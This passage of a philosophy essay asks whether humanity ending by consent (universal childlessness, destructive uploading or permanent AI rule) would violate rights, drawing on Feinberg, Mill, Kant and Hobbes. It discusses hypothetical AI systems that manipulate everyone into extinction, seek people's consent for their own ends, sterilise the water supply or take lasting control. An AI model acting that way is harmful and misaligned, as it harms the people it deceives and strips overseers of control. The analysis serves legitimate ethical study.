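# Would Humanity's End Violate Rights if People Consented to It?

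## The three routes and the terms needed to judge them

Humanity could end without anyone killing or forcing anyone. People might stop having children, move into computers, or hand the running of the world to artificial intelligence (AI), and they might do it willingly, after AI systems had persuaded, paid or tempted them. People usually picture extinction differently, with a war, a disease or a machine killing everyone. Rights-based ethics has a ready objection to that kind of ending. It holds that some acts are wrong because they violate a person's claim, even if the results would be good, and every living person has a claim not to be killed by others. If rights forbid killing people and forcing them, do they also forbid an ending that everyone accepts?

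One objection to ending humanity is that it would violate people's rights and that no later good could make up for this. Philosophers call this objection deontological because it rests on duties rather than results. Whether it still holds if people consent depends partly on what they would be consenting to.

### Three endings by agreement

Childlessness is the simplest route. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) imagines an artificial superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) convincing everyone on Earth that birth is always a net harm and procreation is wrong. Nobody has another child, and the species dies out over about 120 years. Torres thinks this is unlikely but not impossible. Nobody dies early, but humanity ends in the plainest sense because no human beings remain.

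Uploading means running a copy of a person's mind on a computer. Suppose everyone accepts it and the procedure destroys the brain it copies. *Homo sapiens* would then be gone, but whether humanity had ended would depend on how we define "humanity". Torres points out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined it as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and that Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count as human any descendants of at least comparable moral status, biological or not. A world of uploaded minds could still be human under these broad definitions, but under the narrow one, which covers only our species, humanity would end with the last scan. Two people can therefore agree that we should avoid human extinction but disagree about uploading.

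In the authority case, everyone agrees that AI systems will have the final say over laws, armies and resources, and that no later vote can take it back. People survive, go on having children and may live very well. But humanity no longer decides its own future, so this is an end of humanity only in an extended sense. It belongs beside the other two cases because it is just as permanent and because serious people recommend it, though a reader may fairly doubt that this is enough. A piece on whether to hand off to AIs, from the research organisation Forethought, suggests that a future built around something close to current values would probably miss almost all the value it could have had. The piece also discusses the worry that a handoff would disenfranchise people or gradually strip them of power.

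### Claims, duties and waivers

A claim is a right that puts another agent under a duty to its holder. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. For example, an employee has a claim to her wages, so her employer has a duty to her to pay them. Some claims come from contracts. Others bind everyone without any agreement, such as a child's claim against abuse.

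The words "to A" matter because a duty *to* someone differs from a duty merely *regarding* something. Feinberg (1974) draws this distinction in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, which also considers voluntary extinction. We ought to look after the Taj Mahal, for example, but we do not owe this to the building. Someone who let it crumble might wrong the people who love it or the nation that takes pride in it. Feinberg argues that only beings that have or can have interests can hold rights, and that a mere thing has no interests because it has no wishes, aims or growth of its own. A person could therefore believe that we have a duty to keep humanity going and still deny that anyone holds a claim to its continuation.

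Consent can determine whether an act wrongs someone. Suppose a patient with appendicitis refuses an operation and the surgeon operates anyway. He wrongs her, even if he saves her life, because she had a claim that he not cut her open. Had she agreed, the same incision would have wronged nobody. Her agreement would have been a waiver, which releases him from a duty he owed her. The waiver covers only him or his team, and only this operation, so he would still wrong her if he also took out a healthy kidney. She can withdraw it until the anaesthetic takes effect.

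A waiver also doesn't make the operation a good idea. If the surgeon removed a healthy appendix because he wanted the fee, he behaved badly, even though he didn't cut the patient against her will. Similarly, if everyone agreed to end humanity, the ending might violate nobody's rights and still be a terrible mistake.

### Two theories of what a right is

On the will theory, a right is control over another person's duty, so its holder can set it aside. Wenar (2020), in *Two Theories of Rights*, quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's description of the right-holder as "a small scale sovereign". A patient, for example, can hold a surgeon to his duty not to cut her or release him from it. The interest theory explains the same right by what it protects, which is her interest in her body and health and in deciding what happens to both. On this theory, the power to waive a right is usually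 useful to its holder, but some rights may not include it.

The two theories disagree about whether babies have rights and whether there are rights that nobody can give up. Teaching notes from Kharagpur College (2020) give the standard objections to the will theory. It leaves no room for inalienable rights, because a holder could bargain away any right she has, and it implies that infants have no rights, because they cannot understand what claiming or waiving a right would be. On the second objection, Feinberg notes that small children have legal rights that trustees and attorneys press on their behalf, although the children cannot hire, instruct or dismiss these agents and cannot waive anything. So a being can have a right without being able to waive it.

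A will theorist tends to think that a competent adult's agreement to any of the three routes releases whoever owed her a duty. An interest theorist first has to ask whether the right protects something so basic that the duty remains even if its holder agrees. Neither theory is enough by itself to establish that a signature counts as consent.

### Valid consent

Accounts of medical consent generally require that a patient be competent to decide, that she decide voluntarily, and that she have enough information about what she is agreeing to. A patient who signs a form while delirious, under threat from her brother, or believing she is having a tooth out has not released the surgeon from any duty. She must also actually agree. It is not enough that she would have said yes if asked, though doctors do treat unconscious patients in emergencies, and relatives or other surrogates do decide for people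 who cannot.

Competence is a threshold, and an adult who is stubborn, frightened or bad at statistics normally still meets it. Her refusal binds the surgeon even when it is foolish. Voluntariness is harder to judge, because people influence one another all the time and most of that influence is harmless. Coercion, which means getting someone to act by threatening to make her worse off than some relevant baseline, clearly undermines consent. On most accounts, at least some manipulation, meaning influence that is neither force nor honest persuasion, also undermines it. The information condition requires a patient to understand what her surgeon will do and what she stands to lose by it. It cannot require her to know everything he knows, because then nobody could consent to surgery.

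Hospitals apply these conditions to one person facing one procedure, who can ask another doctor for a second opinion. The conditions are harder to apply to all three endings, because everybody would be deciding about something nobody has experienced, perhaps on the advice of the system that proposed it.

### Going extinct and being extinct

Even perfect consent would not settle whether the result was bad. Torres distinguishes *going extinct*, the process by which humanity ends, from *being extinct*, the later state in which no humans exist. Similarly, a person can dread the pain of dying but not mind being dead, or mind both.

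Nearly everyone agrees that human extinction would be bad at least to the extent that it caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will. Torres sorts views on extinction by what they add to this claim.

*Equivalence views* hold that extinction is bad only to the extent that the process of going extinct is bad, so if the process harms nobody, there is nothing to regret. Torres, who holds a qualified version, also puts a contractualist argument by the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns in this group. Under contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Finneron-Burns argues that nobody could reasonably reject a principle permitting an extinction that had no involuntary bad effects on the interests of people now living, so such an extinction would not be wrong.

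*Further-loss views* count a world without people as a loss in its own right, whether of future happiness, of art and science, or of the only moral agents we know of. Derek Parfit held that the difference between 99 per cent of humanity dying and 100 per cent dying is far greater than the difference between peace and 99 per cent dying. On these views, consent does little to reduce the loss. Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy but called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

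According to *pro-extinctionist views*, human extinction would be better than humanity's survival, usually because life contains so much suffering or because humans do so much damage to other living things. Most people with these views still reject murder as a means. David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a harm, accepts a "dying-extinction" through childlessness but rejects a "killing-extinction".

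These are mostly positions about good and bad, as Torres says. A rights objection is different in kind, and Sidgwick's word "crime" hides the difference, because a crime normally has a victim and a universal refusal to have children might have none. The objection applies most easily to the process of going extinct, when there are still people to wrong. It also depends on how people came to agree, and Torres's example shifts on this point. The superintelligence first uses a "superpower" of "social manipulation", but a few paragraphs later it persuades people with "genuinely good philosophical arguments". Torres supposes that equivalence theorists would have no objection to the second method, but that implies nothing about the first.

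### Why the question arises for AI

People have long been able to talk one another out of having children. Now there is the prospect of a single system that could address everyone at once, and engineers must decide what such a system should aim at. Bostrom considered several aims in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Under one, moral rightness, the AI would try to do what is morally right, and we would rely on its superior intellect to work out what that is. This is appealing because our own moral beliefs are probably wrong in places, and we would not want to build them permanently into a machine.

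The correct morality might not favour us. Suppose it is hedonistic, so that an act is right only if no other available act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (Haggstrom, 2014), Bostrom concludes that the AI might turn the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter organised to generate pleasure. Human brains are an inefficient way to produce pleasure, so we would probably all die.

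Moral permissibility is Bostrom's milder target. The AI chooses, from the morally permissible acts, the one humanity would prefer if it had thought longer and knew more, and it shuts itself down if the instruction turns out to have no clear meaning. How much this helps depends on which moral theory is true. Our preferences have plenty of room if morality consists of a few firm constraints, but they may have none if only the best act is ever permissible, in which case the AI could again end up producing hedonium.

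Bostrom said he would be inclined to keep the Milky Way for humans and animals and give up the other hundred billion or so galaxies, and he thought this was consistent with placing great weight on morality. Haggstrom doubts that, because the choice affects only the Milky Way, so pleasure in the other galaxies cannot excuse it. By a hedonist's count, keeping the Milky Way might mean 10^24 thriving beings instead of 10^45 happier ones. Haggstrom still admits that he shares Bostrom's preference.

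Rights-based ethics rejects this arithmetic, because even a very large sum of pleasure does not cancel the claims of the people the AI would have to kill. But people can waive their claims, so the theory is less reassuring as a guide for an AI than it looks. An AI that may not kill people without their consent may still be free to ask for it, and might have its own reasons for wanting them to agree. Bostrom's milder target, what humanity would prefer on reflection, does not solve this problem either, because a prediction of what people would prefer does not waive their claims.

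Someone who asks humanity to accept its end need not be hostile to it. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that we should engineer our own extinction for the sake of our successors. He assumes that we will be able to build artificial minds that are like ours in every morally relevant respect but lack our vices and ailments. Most people accept that we should not seriously harm future generations for a small gain to ourselves. Shiller argues from this that we should also help future generations greatly when we would lose comparatively little, even if doing so changes who they will be. Resources are finite, and artificial beings could use them to live better lives than ours. He concludes that once we can create such beings, the good and decent thing is to let them have the planet.

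Shiller acknowledges that a sceptic might deny that we could make such minds or know that we had, or might hold that something about us is irreplaceable or that we owe future generations little. His step from a duty not to harm to a duty to help is also weaker than he allows, since many people think the duty not to harm is far stricter. But the limits he sets on how humanity may end matter more here than his premises. He rules out force and suicide, and wants humanity to end through generational replacement or a gradual decline in numbers. He grants that a right to reproductive autonomy may leave each person the final choice about having children. The ending he proposes is therefore one that people accept, but he does not explain what would make their acceptance free.

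Judging such an ending, by any of the three routes, means asking in order:

1. Who, if anyone, holds a claim that the ending would violate?
2. Can the holder give that right up?
3. Did people choose free of pressure and manipulation?
4. Did they know enough about what they were accepting?
5. Whose agreement did the ending need, and did all of them give it?
6. Does it matter that an AI set out to obtain their agreement?

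## Whose rights are at stake if people agree to have no children

Of the ways humanity could end, childlessness seems the hardest to object to on grounds of rights. Nobody dies early, and the only people who miss out on life never exist. If it violates a right, that right must belong to someone. The possible holders are the children who are never born, the human species as a whole, the dead whose work goes unfinished, and the people alive when births stop.

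### What it takes to hold a right

Feinberg gives two reasons for his interest principle, which limits rights to beings with actual or possible interests. First, someone must be able to represent a right-holder, as a trustee represents a small child, and a being without interests has nothing for a trustee to represent. Second, a right-holder must itself be able to benefit, and a being without interests has no good of its own. He thinks interests consist of desires and aims, which require at least rudimentary beliefs. Dogs therefore have interests, but redwoods don't, even though they grow and can wither. A law protecting redwoods exists for the sake of the people who enjoy them now or will later.

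The human species fails this test. Feinberg says that a species, unlike an individual elephant, has no interests, because a collection as such has no wants or beliefs. He does think we have a duty to protect threatened species, but one we owe to future human beings. That reason doesn't apply to human extinction, because there would be no future human beings to owe the duty to.

Humanity can't hold rights the way a nation or church might, because it has no constitution or officers. Feinberg argues that a state's rights are ultimately the rights of the people who fill its offices, acting in their official roles. Even if humanity acquired such offices, through a world government for instance, its rights would ultimately be those of its living members, all of whom have agreed in this case.

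### Rights that depend on coming to exist

Children not yet born are better candidates, because they will have interests. The law already protects some of those interests before birth. A court can keep property for a child still in the womb, though the child's right to it lapses if the child dies before birth. If someone negligently injures a child in the womb, the child can sue after being born. Feinberg extends the idea to people who will live five centuries from now. Whoever they are, they will need fertile soil and clean air. He compares them to shadowy figures in the distance, at whom we must not throw bombs even though we may not know who they are or how many there are.

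He calls these rights contingent because they depend on their holders coming into existence. Suppose a company buries leaking waste under a field, and two hundred years later a girl drinks from the well there. The company has wronged her, even though its directors died long before her birth. If nobody ever lives near the field again, the company has wronged nobody in this way.

Feinberg then imagines that all living people voluntarily agree never to have children again, perhaps because the whole world has converted to an ascetic religion that requires sexual abstinence. The species ends within a few decades. His argument about this compact runs as follows:

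1. Only beings that have or can have interests can hold rights.
2. Future people will have interests, so they can hold rights against us now, on condition that they come to exist.
3. Before they exist they have no actual interest in coming to exist, so they have no right to it.
4. If everyone keeps the compact, the condition is never met.
5. The compact therefore violates no right of future people.

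Feinberg concludes that the end of our species would be "deplorable, lamentable, and a deeply moving tragedy" but "would violate no one's rights". He presents this view tentatively. He says he can think of no reason to ascribe a right to come into existence, but allows that there may be one.

He adds that if all human beings could ever agree to this, their agreement would be a symptom that our species is biologically unsuited to survival. He doesn't argue for this claim, and it is doubtful as biology, because people with healthy bodies and instincts could agree because of a religion or a clever argument. The claim makes more sense as a warning. People disagree about almost everything, so if eight billion of them agreed to end the species, we should want to know how it happened. If an AI system had talked them into it, the agreement might be better evidence about that system than about human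 biology.

### Is there a right to be born?

The denial that anyone has a right to come into existence is the step most open to dispute. Courts have sometimes come close to recognising a right to be born. In 1964 the Supreme Court of New Jersey heard the case of a Jehovah's Witness, eight months pregnant, who had refused a blood transfusion on religious grounds. Her doctor had warned that she might die at any minute and that her child would die too. The court ordered the transfusion because the unborn child was entitled to the law's protection, though it was unsure whether an adult who was not pregnant could refuse one.

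Feinberg thinks that such a ruling implies an unconditional right to be born, an idea he finds perplexing. A fetus has no wants or beliefs and so no present interest in being born. We can protect the interests it will have, but only on the assumption that it will be born and have them. In a separate essay, he allows that there can be a right *not* to be born under very special conditions. This fits his account because a child born to nothing but pain exists and has interests that her birth has set back, whereas a child who is never born has no interests.

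Someone could reject his view of fetuses and still accept his view of the compact. The New Jersey fetus existed, and the court could name its mother and its hospital. The children whom the compact prevents have not been conceived. Unlike a right to be born, which would protect a fetus that already exists, a right to be conceived would have to belong to someone of whom no part exists yet.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, defend a claim of this second kind. They reply to the philosophers Elizabeth Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick, who deny that keeping possible people from being born makes extinction wrong. Beard and Kaczmarek say that both assume never existing cannot harm anyone and infer that nobody has a claim to be brought into existence. They suggest that neither philosopher's moral theory rules out such an "existential" claim. They draw on Derek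 Parfit, who argued that starting a person's life can be good for her even if not starting it would not have been worse for her.

If possible people have rights, unanimous consent among the living does not answer the objection that childlessness violates rights. Living people can waive their own rights but not those of possible people, who cannot waive them either.

An existential claim would be a strange sort of right, though, because the only people denied it would never exist, so no one would ever suffer its violation. It would also be denied to an unlimited number of possible people, since a couple who stop at two children would be denying the claims of every other child they could have had. A defender might answer that these claims are weak and that a couple's own reasons for stopping nearly always outweigh them. This would excuse ordinary family planning, but it would also seem to excuse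 the compact, since each couple in it has reasons of the same kind. Adding up the weak claims of trillions of possible people might change that conclusion, but contractualists generally refuse to add up different people's complaints, and Finneron-Burns is arguing as a contractualist.

### Could the dead complain?

The dead may also be victims, though Feinberg does not consider them when he gives his verdict on the compact. He argues in the same essay that some interests outlive their owners. A man who buys life insurance or writes a will has a claim, which survives his death, that others carry out his wishes. Malicious lies can also wrong him after he dies. So people who spent their lives on work meant for later generations may have a claim that those generations exist. Torres describes an "unfinished business argument", on which extinction is bad because it would cut short projects that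 span generations, such as developing a complete scientific theory of the universe.

That argument is difficult to turn into a claim held by the dead. Feinberg's examples rest on promises and reputations, and few people have promised the dead that they will have children. He also says that interests that survive death do not last forever, and he cites a legal rule that prevents people from leaving a fortune to accumulate for a hundred years before their descendants receive it. If the dead cannot control their own money for that long, it is hard to see how they could require a living woman to bear a child.

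### The contractualist version

Feinberg leaves open whether the compact would be wrong for some reason other than rights. Finneron-Burns goes further in *What’s wrong with human extinction?* (2017). She considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong:

- It would prevent millions of people from being born.
- It would mean the loss of rational life and civilisation.
- It would cause existing people to suffer pain or death.
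- It would involve various psychological traumas.

She argues that a contractualist can admit only pain or death and psychological trauma as grounds for objection, because some individual must have those grounds on her own behalf. A person in pain has them, but someone who never exists has no standpoint from which to object. The loss of civilisation might be enormous, but it gives nobody a complaint unless it makes somebody's life go worse.

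Whether people choose childlessness freely becomes decisive because both remaining reasons concern the living, and a living person can accept a burden that it would be wrong to force on her. A woman who chooses not to have children has no grounds for complaint, but a woman sterilised against her will has a complaint as serious as almost any, even though their lives may look similar and the same number of children go unborn.

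In real cases, some of the harm would be involuntary. Suppose a man has never wanted children but despairs at the thought that soon there will be none anywhere. He did not choose what everyone else is doing, so his distress is involuntary, and Finneron-Burns's conclusion covers only extinctions with no involuntary bad effects on living people. That alone doesn't make the others' choice wrong. To spare him, some of them would have to bear and raise children they do not want, and they could object to this more strongly than he can object to his despair. In such cases, a contractualist has to compare complaints, including those of the last people alive, who might grow old with nobody to look after them.

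The result also uses "wrong" in a narrow sense. T. M. Scanlon, who developed this form of contractualism, meant it as an account of what we owe to each other and did not claim that it covers all of morality. Someone can therefore accept that nobody could reasonably reject the childless future and still think it shameful to choose.

### An extinction that nobody minds

To find out what people dislike about extinction, Vinding (2022) describes a scenario without anything they might object to except the absence of later generations. Everyone strongly prefers not to have children. Nobody is worse off for this, and robots without feelings look after the old. People know that their choices will end the species, do not regret it, and consider it the morally best or least bad outcome. The population then dies out without violence. Vinding credits a similar thought experiment to Simon Knutsson (2015).

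Vinding argues against the view that creating happy lives is very important for its own sake. He imagines a button that would force people who have agreed to have no children to procreate, producing a vast number of happy descendants. In a harsher version, pressing it would also make everyone now alive suffer intensely for a large part of their lives. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, could press the button, but that looks monstrous. Vinding argues that if she refuses, she admits that countless happy generations cannot justify overriding the wishes of one generation, so creating them cannot matter as much as she said.

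This argument is strong against someone who thinks only results count, but it works less well against someone who believes in rights. That person can say that the missing generations are an immense loss, but that the right not to be forced into pregnancy outweighs it. People often reason this way about smaller losses. If the only possible donor refuses to give up a kidney, the patient's death is a disaster, but surgeons still may not take the kidney by force. So our reluctance to press the button does not show that the happy lives would have been worth little.

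The example is still useful for thinking about rights, because it separates declining to have children, which gives no one in that world a complaint, from pressing the button, which gives everyone a complaint against the person who did it.

Vinding's example depends on generous assumptions. Everyone in it wants the same thing, which is a much stronger condition than everyone agreeing to it. Members of Feinberg's ascetic religion might give up having children out of duty while still longing for them, and could grieve over this all their lives. The people in Vinding's example also all think that extinction is morally best, but their agreement doesn't make it true. Vinding doesn't say where their preferences came from, so his description would still fit if an AI system had spent thirty years cultivating them.

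### Sidgwick's crime without a victim

Sidgwick, a utilitarian, thought it would be a crime for everyone to refuse to have children, but not for one person to remain celibate. His definition of right conduct explains the difference. John Quiggin, in a critical essay on Sidgwick, *Utilitarianism* (2026), quotes that definition as whatever will produce "the greatest amount of happiness on the whole". One person's celibacy hardly affects that amount, because other people go on having children. If everyone refuses, all the happiness that later generations would have had is lost.

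None of this involves a debt to anyone in particular. Sidgwick says something similar about marriage in *Methods of Ethics*: so far as common sense prescribes it at all, the duty to marry derives from prudence and benevolence rather than standing on its own. He seems to have used "crime" to mean something like the greatest possible waste. A person could accept everything he says about people agreeing to have no children and still agree with Feinberg that it would violate nobody's rights.

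Utilitarians disagree about whether humanity's voluntary end would be a waste. Narveson (1967) discusses the objection that utilitarianism would oblige us to have children whenever they would be happy. The objection assumes that we must produce as much happiness as possible by whatever means. Narveson denies that the classic utilitarians, Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, meant this. They wrote of the greatest happiness of the greatest number. Torres reports that on Narveson's own version of utilitarianism, there is nothing bad about people voluntarily deciding not to have children, so we have no obligation to perpetuate humanity.

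Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, compares two reasons to ensure our survival. One is that we should maximise the number of happy lives. The other, which he offers as an alternative, is that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and that trying to sustain it is the fitting response. This may be the most natural way to express what many people feel about extinction, and it gives a reason against the compact even if every party to it is content. But like our reason to look after the Taj Mahal, it concerns something precious that nobody needs to have a right to.

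### A duty that humanity continue

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas thought that traditional ethics could not even state what is wrong with humanity's ending. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) tests this on Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which requires us to act only on a principle that we could will everyone to follow. On the usual reading, a lying promise fails the test because promises would mean nothing if everybody made false ones. Jonas argues that a principle that ends humanity passes, because there is no self-contradiction in the idea that humanity will one day end, and therefore none in sacrificing the existence of later people for the happiness of present people.

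A Kantian could answer that this is only half of the test. Kant also rejected principles that we can imagine everyone following but cannot rationally will, such as neglecting all one's talents. Perhaps no rational being could will a world with no rational beings in it. Even if that is true, it would at most give living people a duty, without giving possible children a claim.

Jonas himself concludes that the duty needs another basis. Every earlier ethics took the existence of human beings for granted and dealt with how they should treat one another. Now that technology allows us to end human existence, he says, we must ensure that there are still beings who can have obligations, because all other obligations depend on this. He proposes a new imperative, to act so that the effects of one's action are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life. It applies mainly to public policy,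 because private conduct does not have effects on that scale. It would cover a government that promoted universal childlessness, but hardly a couple who stay childless.

Jonas grants that breaking this imperative involves no contradiction and says that its ultimate grounding "can only be metaphysical". Theis (2019), in *The Ethics of Responsibility*, likewise reads Jonas's later book as deriving our responsibility for future generations from ontology, the study of what exists, and in particular from the question of why human beings should exist at all. This grounding will do little to persuade readers who distrust metaphysics, and Jonas himself admits near the end of the lecture that he gets stuck here, because modern science has eroded the foundations from which such norms could come.

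Jonas says that humanity ought to go on even if unhappiness were always to outweigh happiness. A duty owed to future people for their own good would weaken, and perhaps lapse, if their lives were going to be mostly miserable. The duty Jonas describes does not, so it can't be for their benefit, although he once speaks of an obligation "toward the posterity of a distant future", which sounds like a debt to particular people. In his later work he says that responsibility of this kind must be independent of any idea of a right. His objection to the compact is therefore deontological in the broad sense that it rests on a duty, but it does not rest on rights.

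A sharper claim, often attributed to Jonas's book *The Imperative of Responsibility*, is that an individual's right to commit suicide is arguable but mankind's is not. The 1972 lecture does not argue for this claim, so it has to be judged on its merits. Having "no right" to do something can mean that doing it would violate someone's claim, or only that it would be wrong. A trespasser has no right to cross a farmer's field because the farmer has a claim that he stay off it. The owner of the last surviving manuscript of a great poem may have no right to burn it, but only in the second sense, since nobody else has a claim to the manuscript. Mankind could lack a right to end itself in that same sense without wronging anyone. The word "suicide" is also misleading, because suicide cuts a life short, whereas everyone in a childless world could live to ninety.

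### Where people misapply this test

If everyone really agrees to have no children, humanity's end violates no one's rights. The strongest counterargument, the one for existential claims, requires a right whose violation nobody could ever suffer. But it is easy to infer too much from this conclusion or to apply it to the wrong people.

Merely possible people are not victims of a compact to have no children. They are commonly mistaken for victims because the phrase "future generations" covers both the people who will live after us and the people who only might have. Someone who says that the compact betrays billions of unborn children is treating people who will never exist like a girl who exists and is ill from drinking at a poisoned well. Unborn people who will exist do count, however. If one couple changes its mind and has a daughter, she has all the ordinary claims of a child from the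 day she is born, and a society that had closed its schools and stopped training midwives could easily wrong her.

People also go too quickly from "no rights violated" to "permissible", and from there to "good". Feinberg did neither, since he called the compact deplorable. Sidgwick, Frick and Jonas each describe a way in which ending humanity might be wrong, or at least a terrible loss, even if it wronged no one. Someone advising a government or designing an AI system would have to decide whether any of those three was right before treating the absence of a victim as permission to promote childlessness.

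Whether anyone's rights are violated also depends on who prevents the births and how. If an AI system put a sterilising drug in the world's water supply, the same generations would be missing as if people had agreed to have no children, but the AI would have violated the rights of everyone who drank the water. When humanity ends because no children are born, the rights at stake are living people's rights over their bodies and their decisions about having children.

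The other two routes more obviously involve people whose rights could be violated. A person whose brain a scanner destroys is alive when the procedure begins and has a claim against it unless she has waived that claim. If people permanently transferred authority to AI, they would go on having children, who would grow up under arrangements they could not vote to change. On Feinberg's account, those children can already have rights against us. If one of those rights is to a say in how they are governed, their grandparents' agreement does not waive it. An objection on behalf of future people is therefore stronger against transferring authority to AI, where the species survives, than against agreeing to have no children.

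## Which rights a person can give up, and whether authority is one of them

The American Declaration of Independence lists life and liberty among our "unalienable" rights, which their holders cannot give up. If nobody can release another person from the duty not to kill her, then a scan that destroys her brain would violate her right to life even if she consented to it. Putting AI in charge forever might likewise violate people's right to liberty, even after a unanimous vote, if they cannot sign that right away.

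### Waiving a right and relinquishing it

In *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, a lecture published as an article in 1978, Feinberg (1977) argues that someone can believe in an inalienable right to life without opposing euthanasia for patients who ask for it. A person who *waives* a right still has it afterwards, but one who *relinquishes* it gives up the right itself and can no longer hold anyone to the duty that went with it.

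Suppose a man locks himself in a room and throws away the key, after arranging for people to bring food and collect his rubbish at nine every morning. If he changes his mind at ten, he must wait twenty-three hours, but then he can leave, because he never gave up his right to liberty. Another man contracts to become someone's slave for life, in return for a million dollars paid in advance to his favourite cause. Even if he changes his mind, he can come and go only as his master allows.

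Feinberg thinks waiving a right and relinquishing it differ in degree. A person can cancel a weak waiver, the more familiar kind, whenever she likes, as she can cancel a living will. A strong waiver amounts to giving up the right for a short time. Feinberg imagines a spring festival in which armed volunteers hunt one another in a forest for an hour, and nobody can withdraw until the hour is up. A waiver that a person can never cancel is the same as relinquishing the right.

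Life is an awkward case because death can't be reversed. But a patient who asks her doctor to end her life makes the choice herself and can change her mind until the last moment. Feinberg contrasts this with a contract that lets someone else kill you whenever he pleases. Even if you lived to ninety under such a contract, you would have given up your right to life on the day you signed it.

He describes three positions on the right to life:

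- **The paternalist's:** the right is really a duty to go on living, much as a child's right to education is also a duty to attend school.
- **The founding fathers':** people may choose to live or die, but they cannot give away the right to choose.
- **The extreme antipaternalist's:** a free person can relinquish any right, provided her choice is fully voluntary.

Feinberg finds the second position plausible and thinks it is probably what Jefferson meant. He also takes the third seriously, but says we may never have good enough evidence that such a choice was fully voluntary. If so, the state could always refuse to enforce it. Wolfe (2018) opposes euthanasia and argues that the word "unalienable" rules it out. The moral question doesn't depend on what Jefferson meant, since he could have been wrong.

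On the second position, people can consent to two of the three routes to humanity's end. A couple who remain childless are using their right to decide whether to have children, and they can change their minds while still fertile. Someone who agrees to destructive uploading waives her right not to be killed, as a euthanasia patient does. Giving up authority is a harder case, because people who do so permanently give up the power to choose.

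### Can someone sell herself into slavery?

Philosophers debating whether people can give away the power to choose have mostly discussed voluntary slavery. John Stuart Mill rejected it in *On Liberty* (1859). He says we normally leave people's choices alone out of respect for their liberty, but a man who sells himself gives up all use of his liberty after that one act. Mill concludes that the principle of freedom cannot require "that he should be free not to be free".

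This argument depends on the premise that we respect people's choices in order to preserve their ability to choose. Someone could reply that we respect a person's choice because it is hers, so a choice that ends her ability to choose deserves as much respect as any other. We already let dying patients make such choices.

Mill has a better argument in his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). People are usually the best judges of their own interests because they judge from experience. That reason doesn't apply when someone decides now, irrevocably, what will be best for her in the distant future. A person who has never been a slave doesn't know what she is agreeing to when she agrees to become one, and by the time she does, she can't back out. The same argument applies to permanent government by AI, which nobody has lived under. A trial period would help only if people could still end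 it.

Immanuel Kant thought that a person cannot dispose of herself as property, because nothing can be both the owner and the thing owned. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he added that a contract to give up all one's freedom would cancel itself, because whoever made it would no longer be a person and so could have no duty to keep it.

The weak point in Kant's argument against selling oneself into slavery is the claim that a slave is no longer a person and so cannot have a duty to obey. A slave still thinks and chooses, so she could have such a duty. Her master might also claim only a long list of rights over her work and movements, without claiming to own her. A Kantian can answer that an unlimited list amounts to ownership. But people governed by a kindly AI might lose only their say over laws and keep their homes, families and legal protections. Kant's argument works much better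 against total subjection than against this more limited loss.

Robert Nozick accepted voluntary slavery in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). *Slavery contracts and inalienable rights* reports that he thought such contracts both permissible and enforceable, and notes that libertarians disagree about this. The argument depends on people owning themselves in a way that includes the power to sell, but ownership does not always include that power. A citizen's vote is hers, for example, but she may not sell it.

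Some libertarians also doubt that a contract can make a promise of obedience enforceable. *Richman on Inalienable Rights* (2026) defends the view that contracts only transfer title to resources and do not create binding obligations. On that view, someone who sold herself into slavery and then changed her mind would not have to obey her master, though she might have to return his money.

The economist David Ellerman points out in *Translatio versus Concessio* (2012) that earlier writers defended both slavery and autocracy as voluntary contracts. Their opponents therefore had to argue that some contracts are invalid even when both sides agree. Ellerman has done most to revive this argument.

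Ellerman's own argument is about what people can in fact transfer. *Inalienable Rights* argues that a person can obey a master, and the authorities can count her obedience as fulfilling the contract, but she cannot hand over her capacity to act responsibly, so the transfer described in the contract never takes place. Ellerman gives the example of a man hired to commit a burglary. He is still responsible for it, and no court would excuse him because someone else was paying. If he remains responsible when he breaks the law, he also remains responsible when he does honest work.

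This argument also rules out ordinary employment, as Ellerman accepts. Many readers will take that as a sign that the argument is mistaken. The doubtful step is the inference from "she cannot transfer her responsibility" to "she cannot give anyone the right to direct her". A soldier remains responsible for war crimes, but he can still have a duty to obey lawful orders.

Ellerman's argument is also harder to apply to AI because a slave goes on acting, under orders, while people who hand over authority might stop governing altogether. If machines drafted the laws and patrolled the borders, nobody would be passing off human decisions as the machine's. The argument still applies to officials who carry out an AI's instructions, because they remain responsible for what they do. It also applies to the people who put the AI in charge, who can no more disown what it does than someone who hires a burglar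 can disown the burglary.

Ellerman (2024) also defends the broader principle that an institution violates a person's inalienable rights if it in effect treats her as a non-person, even if she consents. This principle rules out permanent AI government only if people without a say in their laws are being treated as non-persons. Slaves obviously are treated this way, but it is not obvious that well-treated subjects are.

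### Delegating authority and abdicating it

People often delegate authority. A client lets her lawyer negotiate for her, and a parliament lets a central bank set interest rates. Both can take the power back. If they could not, they would have *abdicated* it. Thomas Hobbes, John Locke and Jean-Jacques Rousseau disagreed about whether a whole people can abdicate its authority.

Hobbes thought people could give up authority over themselves. In *Leviathan* (1651), everyone agrees with everyone else to authorise a sovereign and to treat all his acts as their own. The sovereign promises nothing in return, so he has no promise to break. No subject can accuse him of wronging her, because she is the author of whatever he does. On this view, if people authorised an AI in the same way, it could close every hospital in the country without wronging any of them.

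Hobbes accepted this because he thought the alternative to undivided, permanent power was war of all against all. Countries with elections and divided powers have since survived for centuries, which makes that premise hard to believe. Even Hobbes held that subjects owe obedience only while the sovereign can protect them, and that they never lose the liberty to defend their own lives. As Feinberg explains, Hobbes thought nobody in his right mind would bargain that liberty away, so even a condemned prisoner has no duty to help his executioner.

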